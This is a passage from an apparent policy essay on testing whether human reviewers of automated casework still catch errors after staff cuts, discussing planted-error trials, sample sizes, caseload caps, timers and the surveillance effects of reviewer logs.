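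The test has to use the caseload reviewers will have after the cut. If reviewers in a pilot handle 40 files a day and catch 80% of planted errors, the agency learns little about how many they would catch at 60. A better design randomly assigns one group of reviewers to the current caseload and another to the planned one, and gives both the same planted errors. The agency decides in advance how large a drop in detection it will accept, as the Swedish breast-screening researchers did for interval cancers.

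Reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 70% requires about 290 planted errors in each group. If ten reviewers each handle 50 files a day and 1% of those files are planted, reaching that number takes only 58 working days, or about 12 weeks. The invented agency that booked a saving of 24 posts when the real saving was 14 would forgo about £132,000 in genuine savings by waiting, but it would avoid cutting about ten reviewers it still needed.

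People who know they are in a trial may also try harder than usual. The agency could therefore reduce staff in stages, leaving a few posts empty as people retire and checking after each stage that detection hasn't fallen. It should keep some planted errors in the queue permanently, because the software, the cases and the reviewers will all change.

### Idling, queues and surveillance

Reviewers can easily meet a minimum time per case without reviewing anything, by opening the file and clicking "accept" when the timer runs out. Compulsory waits also had mixed results in experiments. A time floor is therefore more useful for flagging files that need a second look, such as one closed in four seconds, than for proving that a review took place. Files that stay open for twenty minutes may also need a second look.

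Caps on caseloads can lengthen queues, which was also the main argument against limiting radiologists' workload. If the office with ten reviewers lowers each reviewer's target from 60 files a day to 52, 80 files will go undone every day unless it hires about one and a half more reviewers, at a cost of some £62,000 a year. Without that money, a cap spares some people wrong decisions but makes others wait longer for theirs. However, output can stay high without individual quotas, as it did in the US immigration courts.

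The objection that logs are a form of surveillance is harder to answer. Software that records every document a reviewer opens monitors them closely, and managers can easily turn it into another production dashboard. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and some evidence that it increased stress. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring when it was transparent and less invasive. A log can also discourage overrides, as seems to have happened in Poland's job centres.

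An employer can reduce these risks by reporting results for teams instead of individuals, telling reviewers that the queue contains planted errors, and agreeing not to use the results for discipline. Pooling results also produces a useful sample sooner. At 60 files a day with 1% planted, one reviewer would take about four months to see 50 planted errors, while a team of ten would see that many in less than two weeks. But a team's average can hide one person who approves everything, as happened for three years at the Philadelphia veterans' office, so someone outside the reviewers' chain of management may still need access to the individual records.

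Planted cases also add work, but not much if the system reveals the test as soon as the reviewer rejects the file. At 60 files a day with 1% planted, they would then add about three minutes a day. If reviewers had to complete the full 35-minute override before learning that the applicant didn't exist, planted cases would take up to 21 minutes a day, or 5% of the time reviewers have for files. The target should be lowered to account for this time, or the tests will leave less time for real applicants.
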